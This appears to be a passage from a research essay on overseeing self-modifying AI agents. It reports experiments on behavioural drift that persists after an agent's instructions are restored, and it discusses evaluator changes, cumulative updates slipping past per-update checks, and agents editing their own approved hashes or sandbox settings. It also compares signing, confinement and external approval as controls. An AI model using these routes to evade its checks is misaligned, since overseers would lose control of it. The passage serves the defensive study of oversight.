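Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe a change. With values Tallam chose for illustration and did not measure, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weight changes 0.90. The self-description changes most often, but people can easily read and restore it.

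Tallam ran a small experiment to test whether restoring an agent's self-description also restores its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and began with instructions to reason carefully and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be brief and decisive. The agent then built up memories from interactions in which users preferred speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original instructions but kept the memories.

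In each condition, the agent answered five difficult questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The original agent scored 2.0, the edited agent 7.0 and the restored agent 5.4. The share of the change that remained was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained after the visible file was restored. But the experiment had no agent that received the same user feedback and kept its original instructions throughout. Such an agent might also have become more decisive, so the feedback may have caused some of the remaining shift.

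A second experiment tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, repeated three times, and measured how much the meaning of each answer differed from the original agent's answer. The memory in this experiment was a fixed set of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. After Tallam restored the instructions, an average of 78% of the difference remained for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Tallam acknowledges that the result can't distinguish the lasting influence of memory from a general tendency of models to answer differently when they receive extra text.

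Checking updates one at a time can miss gradual change. Suppose the operator accepts any update that raises the share of invoices paid without a query by no more than one percentage point. After 20 updates, the share could have risen by 20 points even though every update passed the check. Tallam recommends comparing behaviour with a fixed baseline and raising an alert when the total change grows too large. The operator would also need to set a new baseline after an intended change, or the alert would keep going off.

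### Changes to the evaluator or the updater

The program that evaluates an agent may change too. Suppose the old evaluator flags harmful actions in 8% of tests of version 10 of an agent, and a new evaluator flags them in 5% of tests of version 11. If the old evaluator flags them in 12% of the version 11 tests, the apparent improvement came from the change of evaluator. The operator then has to examine the cases where the two evaluators disagree, because the new one may be missing real harm or correcting the old one's false alarms.

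Gong and colleagues recommend scoring saved versions with both evaluators and keeping a fixed reference for comparison. The reference shouldn't be the only test, since it may miss new kinds of failure.

Even an unchanged evaluator can favour harmful changes. Gong and colleagues measure this by comparing the average risk of all proposals with the average risk of those selected. In their example, one proposal leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and an equally weighted alternative 30% of the time, for an average of 20%. If the evaluator always selects the riskier proposal, perhaps because it completes more tasks, selection adds 10 percentage points of risk. An operator can calculate this increase only by also keeping and testing the rejected proposals.

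A change to the updater can do more lasting damage than a change to one skill, because removing a security check from the procedure for admitting skills affects every skill that arrives later. When TUF replaces its root keys, it requires signatures from the old keys as well as the new ones, so the new keys can't authorize themselves. An operator could do the same by having the people responsible for the current updater and evaluator approve any replacement. Gong and colleagues say that a proposed change must not be able to modify or replace the authority that approves it.

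### Three approaches to control

One approach is to extend signing and metadata to every part of an agent. The best argument for this is that other controls depend on identifying exactly which version is running. Without that, an operator can't reliably approve, revoke or restore a version. Credentials can also depend on the version. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* cites a kind of certificate that can cancel an agent's credential when its recorded model, tools or permissions change, so an unapproved change to any of these automatically ends the agent's access.

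The main objection is that a hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. The operator must either constantly review harmless edits or leave some parts out of the hash, and memory would be the most tempting part to omit.

Another approach is to limit what each component can do. This can work even when every signer and reviewer has made a mistake, as the experiments with signed tools that leak data showed. Samuel and colleagues also argue in their paper on TUF that a later update may be able to repair the system if malicious software can't interfere with the updater. For an agent, this means preventing its skills and its own code from changing the updater.

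However, an agent often needs permission for actions that could cause harm. An invoice agent that can pay suppliers can pay the wrong one, and a financial adviser that can read the web can repeat biased advice. Tighter limits prevent more of this harm but let the agent do less of its job.

The remaining approach is to keep approval and authority outside the agent. Signing and confinement both depend on this to some extent, because an agent that can edit its list of approved hashes or its sandbox settings can bypass these protections. An outside ledger can also limit the combined actions of an agent's successors, even if nobody understands every change in their code.

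The strongest objection is that people may not be able to make good decisions quickly enough. If an agent proposes 50 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, one person needs more than eight hours a day to keep up. A tired reviewer may approve changes without reading them, and AI reviewers may miss the same problems the agent does.

Outside authority also requires changes to how organizations run agents. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.
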